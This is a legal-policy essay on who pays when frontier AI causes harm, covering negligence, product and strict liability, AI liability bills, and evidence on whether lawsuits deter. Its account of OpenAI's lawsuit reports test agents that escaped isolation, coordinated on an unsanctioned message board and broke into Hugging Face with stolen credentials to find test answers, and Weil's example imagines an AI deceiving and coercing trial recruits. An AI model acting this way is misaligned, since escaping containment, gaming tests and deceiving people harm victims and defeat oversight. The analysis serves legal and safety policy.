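The duty is easy to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people or property that their activities foreseeably put at risk. The developer can owe this duty even though the hospital never dealt with it, and nothing in its terms of service can take away the family's claim. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies that build on their models, but such contracts only settle which firm pays in the end and don't bind people who never agreed to them.

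A court then has to decide what reasonable care required. Under a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, a defendant should have taken any precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Economists use the same standard. In practice courts lean on evidence that is easier to assess, and breaking a safety statute or ignoring an industry standard counts heavily against a defendant. The family would have a good case if every other large developer screened requests for hacking help and this one didn't. If no developer screened them, the family would need experts to explain why they all should have, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that many leading experts have close ties to the developers.

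Causation is harder, because the family must first show that the shutdown killed the patient. In September 2020 a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced an ambulance to take a dying woman to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. German prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but couldn't prove that the delay had caused her death.

The family must also show that the developer's carelessness led to the shutdown. They would have to find out which model the gang used and show that the gang could not have done the same damage with another model. An agent that acts alone is easier to trace, since the developer or its customer will usually have logs of what it did.

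The gang's involvement creates a further problem, because judges once tended to hold that a deliberate crime by someone else relieved a careless defendant of liability. The modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is to let the claim proceed if the crime was foreseeable. A developer would struggle to call a cyberattack unforeseeable if its own safety framework lists cyberattacks among the dangers it tests for. But judges have latitude in deciding what is foreseeable, and they sometimes use it to reject claims they consider unwise. Some courts have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings, while others have not, so the family's chances may depend on the state.

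When an AI agent causes harm on its own, there is no criminal to blame, but the developer and the business that deployed the agent can blame each other. Under California's AB 316, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they used ordinary care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on AI legislation.

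The last step limits who can collect. The family can recover for the death, and the hospital can recover for equipment the attack ruined. But the hospital probably can't recover all the income it lost while its systems were down, because negligence law generally excludes financial losses that don't follow from an injury or damage to the plaintiff's property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost customers during a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Courts disagree about whether wiped data counts as damaged property. A cyberattack can cost an economy billions without physically damaging anything, so a careless developer may owe far less than the harm it caused, even if the victims prove everything else.

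### Defective products and dangerous activities

The plaintiffs could try to avoid proving carelessness by suing under product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, including injuries to bystanders. Liability is strict when a single item is made with a flaw, so the manufacturer must pay even if it was careful. When the complaint is about the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the firm was careless. The family might argue that the same model with a better filter on hacking requests was such an alternative.

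Anyone suing a developer under product liability law would first have to persuade a court that a model is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on software, which usually wasn't considered a product unless it came inside a physical object. That has begun to change. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed where it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company had argued, in a motion reproduced in teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), that the First Amendment bars tort suits over harmful speech. The judge wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle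 in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Product liability fits the gang's attack better than an agent's escape from a laboratory, because it applies to products that a firm sells or distributes. A developer that is still testing an agent has not sold or distributed it.

Someone who stores explosives in a city must pay for the harm if they blow up, however careful the person was. Courts apply this strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, considering how big the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but judges rarely add activities to the list. Judges also tend not to apply the rule to dangerous objects that have left the defendant's control, so an agent that escapes from the developer's own computers is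 a better candidate than a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download. A model that customers use over the internet but that stays on the developer's servers falls somewhere in between.

Under this doctrine, a developer can defend against a negligence claim by arguing that no amount of care could have made the agent reliable, but the same argument supports holding the developer strictly liable.

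### How the choice of rule changes what a developer does

The difference between negligence and strict liability is easiest to see in a test that might go wrong. Suppose a developer wants to measure how well its agents can hack, and each run of the test is worth $30,000 to the firm. Without special isolation, a run exposes outsiders to $100,000 of expected harm. Isolation costs $10,000 a run and reduces the expected harm to $40,000. (The numbers are invented.)

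A firm that expects courts to get the facts right will pay for isolation under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, skipping a $10,000 precaution that prevents $60,000 of harm is careless, so the firm would owe damages. Under strict liability, the firm would owe damages whether or not it was careless, so the precaution saves it $60,000.

But the firm runs more tests under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, it isolates its agents, owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and makes $20,000 on every test. Society loses $20,000 each time, because a benefit of $30,000 comes with $50,000 in costs. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay the whole $50,000, so it doesn't run the test.

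That is the right result only if the firm gets all the benefits. Suppose each run also teaches hospitals how to defend themselves, which is worth $30,000 to them and nothing to the developer. The test is now worth $60,000 in total, and society should want it. The firm still won't run it under strict liability, but it could under a negligence rule.

The rules also differ when only the developer knows what it did. If victims could prove carelessness in only one case out of twenty, a firm that skipped isolation would expect to pay $5,000 a run under negligence. That is less than isolation costs, so the firm would take the risk. The Future of Life Institute makes this argument for its model state law: "Victims can't prove what they can't see". The bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

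American courts already reduce this problem somewhat by letting plaintiffs demand a firm's internal records if their suit survives an early motion to dismiss. But Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a developer may then avoid investigating a danger for fear that its findings will later help a plaintiff. They suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, count them as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks.

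Strict liability doesn't help victims who can't trace the harm to the developer. It is therefore more useful for harm caused by runaway agents, which leave logs on the developer's own systems, than for harm caused by criminals who hide their tools.

### The lawsuits so far

The private suits mostly concern conversations rather than cyberattacks. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI for negligence and defective design, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to suicide. OpenAI answered that Raine had misused the product in breach of its terms. Other families have brought similar suits. The chat logs show exactly what the model told the victim, an advantage the hospital would lack, but these plaintiffs still have to prove that the chatbot's words caused the death.

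State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026), and the state seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT by mid-November. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

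California's suit is much closer to the hospital case. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 carried out the attack. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

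Van der Merwe and colleagues had considered a similar hypothetical case two years earlier, and thought it plausible that existing negligence law would make the developer pay. In their case, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The real agents did much less damage, and most of what Hugging Face lost was probably staff time, so even a successful negligence suit might recover little money. Weil's proposal to punish near misses is meant for events like this one.

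California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, accusing them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The suit does not rely on negligence. It alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

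These claims avoid the hardest parts of the hospital's case because the state doesn't have to show that a particular person suffered a compensable injury. The state can also ask a judge to order changes before anything worse happens, and it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, but courts can count in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson. The total was that high largely because the trial judge had counted each misleading communication about the company's pelvic mesh as a separate violation.

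Public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that the public shares, is less predictable because courts disagree about how far it extends. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid marketing. California's courts had already applied it to companies that promoted lead paint, a precedent that should help Bonta.

OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it would be a good defense to negligence only if the other labs had been equally careful and still failed. OpenAI has since built more isolated test environments and restricted its agents' internet access. Courts generally wouldn't let a plaintiff use those improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because that could discourage repairs.

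The suit also bears on OpenAI's unusual structure. Fried and Reiter doubted that attorneys general had the will to police the company's mission. In September 2025, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about chatbot harms, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), but he sued fourteen months later. His claims rest on general consumer and nuisance law rather than OpenAI's promises about its mission, but they suggest that at least one attorney general is willing to fight the company in court.

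Courts have so far decided little that would help the hospital. In *Garcia*, a design claim against a chatbot company survived a motion to dismiss, but the ruling doesn't establish what a careful frontier developer must do or whether it must pay for a stranger's crime. None of the states' suits has reached trial. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their makers have to be.

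### Proposals to change the rules

Several proposals would answer some of these questions by statute. None of the American ones has become law, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Must victims prove carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 | Not always, but they must show a defect or another listed ground |
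| CLAIM Act (US) | House discussion draft, October 2026 | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Senate proposal, announced September 2026 | Yes, to hold a developer liable |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Adopted; covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | No, but they must show a defect, which courts can sometimes presume |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Withdrawn in 2025 | Yes, with help on evidence and causation |

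The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle whether AI is a product. Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue a developer for a defective design or a failure to warn, among other grounds, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Under the bill's text, on congress.wiki, a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the incident is the kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else. That would help victims sue when an agent hacks a hospital unprompted, since the break-in itself looks like a malfunction. It would help less in the case of the gang, whose model may have worked exactly as its maker designed it.

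The bill is less clear about an agent that escapes during testing. Its definition of a developer includes a firm that builds a system for its own use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section account. But the inference applies to defects that existed "at the time of sale or distribution", and the developer may never sell or distribute a test agent.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as making it easier for third parties to sue. The hospital and the family are third parties, and under the draft they would not have to argue about what a careful developer does, which is the part of the case they are least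 equipped to win.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would instead amend the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent and so works badly when no human meant to hack anyone. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause damage. Reports on October 1 differed on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as upcoming.

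The bill still makes liability depend on carelessness, but it could help the hospital a lot. The hacking law already counts the cost of responding to an attack and the revenue lost while service was down as part of a victim's loss, and negligence law often excludes both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed at a Senate hearing letting victims sue developers under the same law, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Ohm would add strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death.

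The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software is a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced because a criminal also contributed to the harm.

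In Europe, the patient's family would therefore have a fairly strong claim if the model was defective. The hospital would have no claim under this directive, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes. A developer is also not liable if it shows that it never put the product on the market, so the directive probably wouldn't cover harm caused by an agent that escaped from testing.

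The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, might have filled part of that gap. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. A business like the hospital could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, leaving such claims to each country's ordinary law.

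### How much should depend on lawsuits?

Van der Merwe and colleagues see lawsuits as gap-fillers, a view Weil attacked. They would keep tort law even after regulation is in place, because courts can judge new dangers one at a time and an industry finds it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But cases can take years or decades, and most settle without producing a precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that liability restrains only firms that recognize their own risks, so the most recklessly optimistic firm may be the first to release a dangerous model.

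Weil replies that legislatures can fix the rules in advance, since developers respond to the expectation of paying rather than the payment itself. For overconfident firms, Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital instead. Weil admits that this is a hybrid of liability and regulation. It is also a substantial concession, because the requirement works much like a license, with an insurer or investor instead of a regulator deciding whether the release can go ahead.

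They also disagree about strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear it would discourage useful work whose benefits go to others, such as the hacking test, from which hospitals learn to defend themselves. Weil would subsidize that work and still make the firm pay for its accidents. In the example, a subsidy of $30,000 a run would solve the problem. But the government would have to know what the test was worth to hospitals, and Weil's own objection to regulators is that they know less than the firms do.

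Weil's argument about invention is stronger. A regulator can require safeguards that already exist, and negligence law mostly does the same. A developer that pays for every accident also has a reason to look for safeguards nobody has thought of. That incentive matters more for AI than for most technologies, because no one yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

Weil accepts that tort law can't handle some problems. Election disinformation, for example, injures no one in a way that courts can compensate. A developer may also be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its model, no matter how much it would owe afterward, so Weil would accept security rules and direct government help against such theft.

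The Trump administration now talks about liability much as Weil's side does. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. But Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, while Weil's argument depends on legislatures changing that law first. In October, Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." That may be too strong if the developer tested its agents carelessly, but it fairly describes the hospital's position if the developer took reasonable care and the agent broke in anyway.

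## Does the threat of lawsuits make firms safer?

Weil's argument assumes that developers will take more care if they expect to pay for accidents. Doctors, drivers and manufacturers have been liable for accidents for decades. Legislatures occasionally remove or limit that liability, and economists can check whether accidents then increase.

The evidence on whether liability makes firms safer is less clear than the theory. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) surveyed reviews of the research in *Does Tort Deter?* and concluded that in every field but one, "we do not know" whether liability reduces harm. The exception was the liability of company directors. Seven studies found that directors insured against shareholder suits took more risks, such as overpaying for other companies. That fits the theory, since insured directors have less to lose from a suit. But directors planning something risky also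 have more reason to buy insurance, so the insurance may not have caused the risk-taking.

### Doctors and drivers

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped what patients could win for pain and suffering in malpractice suits. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after such caps. An earlier draft compared the five states with 26 that adopted no caps in those years and put the increase at 10% to 15%, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's review in Jotwell. Deaths did not noticeably increase.

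The obvious explanation is that hospitals took less care once mistakes cost them less. Engstrom finds this surprising, because only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and a doctor's insurance premium usually doesn't depend on how often patients have sued that doctor. Zabinski and Black used hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and they admit that some other change in the five states could explain the result.

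U.S. service members can't sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but family members treated there can, and so can service members treated by civilian providers. Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared these groups in *Defensive Medicine*, using base hospital closures that changed where people went for treatment. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5% and did patients no measurable harm. Much of the saving seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. This evidence suggests that the threat of lawsuits leads doctors to order tests that protect themselves more than their patients.

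Both studies could be right, because a statewide cap weakens the whole hospital's reason to be careful, while the military rule affects only some of its patients. A doctor can skip a scan for one patient who can't sue, but a hospital won't stop counting its surgical instruments because some of its patients can't sue. Still, most of the other research is closer to Frakes and Gruber's findings. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe eight studies of how similar caps affect the quality of care, six of which found no effect. Engstrom suggests that earlier researchers may have missed the effect because they mostly counted deaths and looked only at the period just after a cap, while Zabinski and Black found that care got worse gradually.

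Research on driving is just as divided. From the 1970s, many states adopted no-fault laws, under which people hurt in a crash claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue the driver who caused it. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied every state and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Using a statistical method meant to separate the laws' effects from other differences between states, they estimated that no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%. This suggests drivers became less careful or drove more. They also found that wider use of car insurance led to more deaths, which is a reason for caution about Weil's plan to require developers to buy insurance.

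Of the eleven no-fault studies that van Rooij and Brownlee count, six found 2% to 15% more deaths and five found no effect. The effect may be hard to detect partly because careless drivers risk their own lives, so the fear of a lawsuit adds little to their existing reasons for care. Lawsuits could matter more to a company, which risks only money.

### Pilots who can't sue

People hurt in small-plane crashes used to sue the manufacturer even when the plane was decades old. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most manufacturer liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats that were at least 18 years old.

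*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) followed a sample of 20,000 American planes from 1982 to 2003. A plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11% when its maker's liability ended. The published version gives 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. The drop was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after the law passed. When Helland and Tabarrok ran the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, they found no drop.

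The manufacturers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier, so the improvement must have come from the owners and pilots. They retired old planes sooner, flew less at night, and wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Pilots already risked death, so it seems odd that they would become more careful because their families could no longer sue Cessna. Part of the explanation may be that a dead passenger's family, unable to sue the manufacturer, had more reason to sue the owner. In that case, the fear of lawsuits still encouraged care, but among owners, who could do more than the manufacturer to prevent an accident.

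The study can't show whether lawsuits had made manufacturers design safer planes. Some evidence suggests that lawsuits made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which they say cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying old ones, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. They probably blame lawsuits for too much of the fall in sales, since high interest rates and expensive fuel also hurt the industry at the time. But Cessna, which had stopped making small planes, started again soon after the 1994 law.

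Congress let people who were not aboard the plane, such as someone on the ground when it crashed, keep the right to sue the manufacturer however old the plane is. That makes sense, because people on the ground can't protect themselves the way a pilot can by deciding not to fly at night. A business that uses an AI agent is like the pilot. It can limit what the agent has access to, and it might do so more carefully if it couldn't sue the developer. If someone else's agent attacks a hospital, the patients are more like the people on the ground.

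### When suppliers and manufacturers leave

In the late 1980s, patients began to have serious problems with artificial jaw joints. The leading manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Implants were a small part of these companies' business, and many stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

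*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studied American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The lawsuits had cut off supplies that inventors at other companies needed, while the polymer makers kept inventing as before. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patents recovered in the following years.

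Galasso and Luo expect that the same thing could happen in AI. A developer sells one model to thousands of businesses, as DuPont sold its polymers, and it could turn away the customers most likely to get it sued. The public would lose out if some of these were turned away, such as a start-up that helps doctors read scans. But if the developer stopped giving strangers detailed help with dangerous viruses, liability would be working as it should.

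The Supreme Court described in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) how lawsuits led two of the three American manufacturers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to stop making it. Parents claimed that the whooping cough component had caused brain damage. Manufacturers faced nine suits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. The remaining manufacturer estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

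In 1986 Congress largely replaced these lawsuits with a compensation scheme funded by a tax on each dose. People with vaccine injuries take their claims to a special court and don't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. They can reject the award and sue over a manufacturing flaw or a poor warning, but not over the vaccine's design.

A firm that must pay for all the harm a useful product causes but earns only part of the benefit may stop making it, just as the developer under strict liability gave up a hacking test that would have helped hospitals. Vaccines are especially vulnerable to this problem because they also protect people who haven't taken them, and the manufacturer isn't paid for that protection.

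The scheme's effect on new vaccines is hard to isolate. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, in which clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold after three policy changes. The 1986 scheme was one of them, but the other two increased demand for vaccines. Manufacturers also needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they could sell a vaccine, as they had before the scheme. Anyone who proposes a similar scheme for AI developers should explain what would take the FDA's place.

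### Does liability stop invention?

The implant and vaccine cases support the business scholar Michael Porter's 1990 claim that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", but broader studies mostly don't. In the 1980s, large American firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. States that reduced doctors' liability had fewer medical device patents afterward, perhaps because doctors became less interested in devices that would reduce their risk of being sued.

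*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) may be the most useful study for frontier AI because it looks at what manufacturers did when patients sued them directly. It covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation, with about 215,000 cases in all. While the litigation lasted, typically seven years, a sued firm was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product of the kind in dispute. The decline among its competitors was about half as large. New products recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the firms did not slow down in other product lines or patent less.

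The devices that came out during and after the litigation also seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and while the litigation lasted, more of the firms' patents were about safety. Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have kept the new devices away from their sickest patients. But the patent data don't have these weaknesses, and they also suggest that the devices became safer.

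Lawsuits seem to have made manufacturers more careful, but also to have caused years of delay. Some of the delay was probably wasteful, because lawyers warn firms that a safer design can be used as evidence against the old one. But for an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, a slower release could be part of the benefit.

The lawsuits also depended on what the public knew. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database it kept from the public. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, while the hidden ones had no detectable effect. If OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, as California alleges, victims of the others may not know they have anyone to sue.

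### What carries over to AI

The threat of lawsuits had a good chance of making firms safer in these fields because accidents were common enough for firms and insurers to learn from them. Victims also usually knew whose product or treatment had hurt them, and the defendant could usually pay. Only some AI harms meet these conditions.

| Harm | How common is it? | Can victims trace it? | Can a large developer pay? |
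|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives harmful advice | Common | Usually, from the chat log | Yes |
| An agent breaks into a company | Occasional | Often, from the developer's logs | Usually |
| Someone uses a model to start a pandemic | Unknown | Perhaps never | No |

The older research should apply best to chatbots. Firms that faced suits over teenagers' suicides changed their products. OpenAI announced parental controls and better handling of users in distress, and Character.AI introduced a separate version for minors, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2025, Character.AI also stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

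But regulators, politicians and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time, so nobody can say how much of this the lawsuits achieved. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, which was involved in the suits, said in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that the age limit "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since adults are vulnerable too. The suits also did not deter every competitor. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that Meta began allowing explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots after families had sued Character.AI.

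Legal advice from chatbots shows what can happen when companies have little reason to fear a law. Most states forbid anyone but a lawyer to advise people on their particular legal problems. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 chatbots released since 2023 on the victims' legal problems from 65 court cases about people who had broken this rule. About 58% of the answers gave advice that only a lawyer may give. Newer chatbots gave more legal advice than older ones and were less likely to suggest seeing a lawyer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave far more legal advice than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released when Anthropic's written principles still treated such advice as a hazard.

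The audit did not test the effect of lawsuits. The change may help people who can't afford a lawyer, and a developer whose chatbot sends everyone to a lawyer may be protecting itself from liability more than helping users. However, the lawyers who checked a sample of the conversations found some dangerous advice, including immigration advice that could bring people to the attention of officials trying to deport them.

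Many people with good claims over everyday AI harms will never win anything. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal court opinions, found that AI cases were mostly disputes between companies. Courts often ended claims before considering the harm, because the plaintiff had no standing to sue or had agreed to arbitration. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) adds that AI legal services often limit their liability by contract, and that proving a case can cost too much to be worthwhile.

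Doctors are also rarely held liable for malpractice. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that 2% to 3% of patients injured by negligence file a claim and half of those get money, so doctors pay for at most 1.5 of every 100 injuries their negligence causes. Research on crime suggests that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. If that is also true of companies, the threat of an enormous but unlikely judgment after a catastrophe will deter them less than its size suggests.

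Successful suits over chatbots may not do much to prevent catastrophes either. In the device study, the slowdown was limited to the kind of product that patients had sued over. A developer that loses a case about suicide will probably improve how its model talks to people in distress, but it doesn't have to improve its safeguards against biological weapons. Seven years is also a long time in AI, and a court could still be hearing a case about a model after its developer had replaced it several times.

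Nobody can test directly whether liability prevents AI catastrophes. If five developers each had a 1% chance per year of causing one, we would expect about one every 20 years. If liability halved the risk, we would expect one every 40 years, and it could take generations to notice the difference. Firms would also have to respond to a kind of lawsuit that no one had ever brought. If Zabinski and Black are right, hospitals seem to respond to the prospect of future suits, but their managers have already seen many malpractice suits.

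## What can law do about harm too large for any firm to pay?

A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, even if it causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil would make such a firm pay earlier, after a smaller accident, when it can still afford to. Other proposals would draw money from insurers, rival developers or the government.

### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

Courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, mostly to punish malicious or reckless conduct. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using them to make a developer pay for a risk it took, even if the worst outcome didn't happen.

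In Weil's example, an AI system recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives and coerces others into joining. A hundred of them fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The people who released the system didn't intend any of this, and they couldn't have known that its misbehavior would be so limited. If a jury found that releasing it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $2 billion, and each of the hundred patients would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

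Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when it trained or released the model.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is all the payable harm that the developer should have expected to cause.
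- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. EA is the average elasticity across all the payable harm.

If precautions that halve the small harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. Suppose half of a developer's payable harm comes from agents that break into computers, with an elasticity of 1, and half comes from bad medical advice, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so victims of break-ins would receive five-sixths of the punitive damages and patients given bad advice would receive one-sixth. This would give the developer the most reason to take the precautions that also do the most to reduce catastrophic risk.

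The drug-trial example doesn't adjust for the chance that the trial goes wrong. A developer that owes $2 billion only if the trial goes wrong expects to pay less than that, unless that outcome is certain. Dividing by CT corrects for this, as long as CT is the harm the developer should have expected in advance. If the trial had a 20% chance of going wrong, CT is $2 million rather than $10 million, and the punitive damages total $10 billion. Weil's post is inconsistent here, because it also describes estimating CT by adding up the harm the system actually did, which would remove the correction.

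For the $50 billion developer, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe means $10 billion of expected harm. The firm already bears $0.5 billion of that, since it could lose everything it has, so N, the remainder, is $9.5 billion. Suppose the same weakness in its models also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's computers. To make the firm bear the remaining $9.5 billion, the punitive award for that accident must be $47.5 billion, which the firm can barely pay. The firm now expects to lose the full $10 billion. The $1 billion safeguards would halve that, so the firm buys them.

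But if the smaller accident has only a 5% chance, the award must be $190 billion, and the firm can't pay it. The table leaves out the smaller accident's ordinary damages.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Award needed | Most the firm can pay | Expected punitive payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $47.5 billion | $47.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 10% | $95 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $190 billion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
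| 1% | $950 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |

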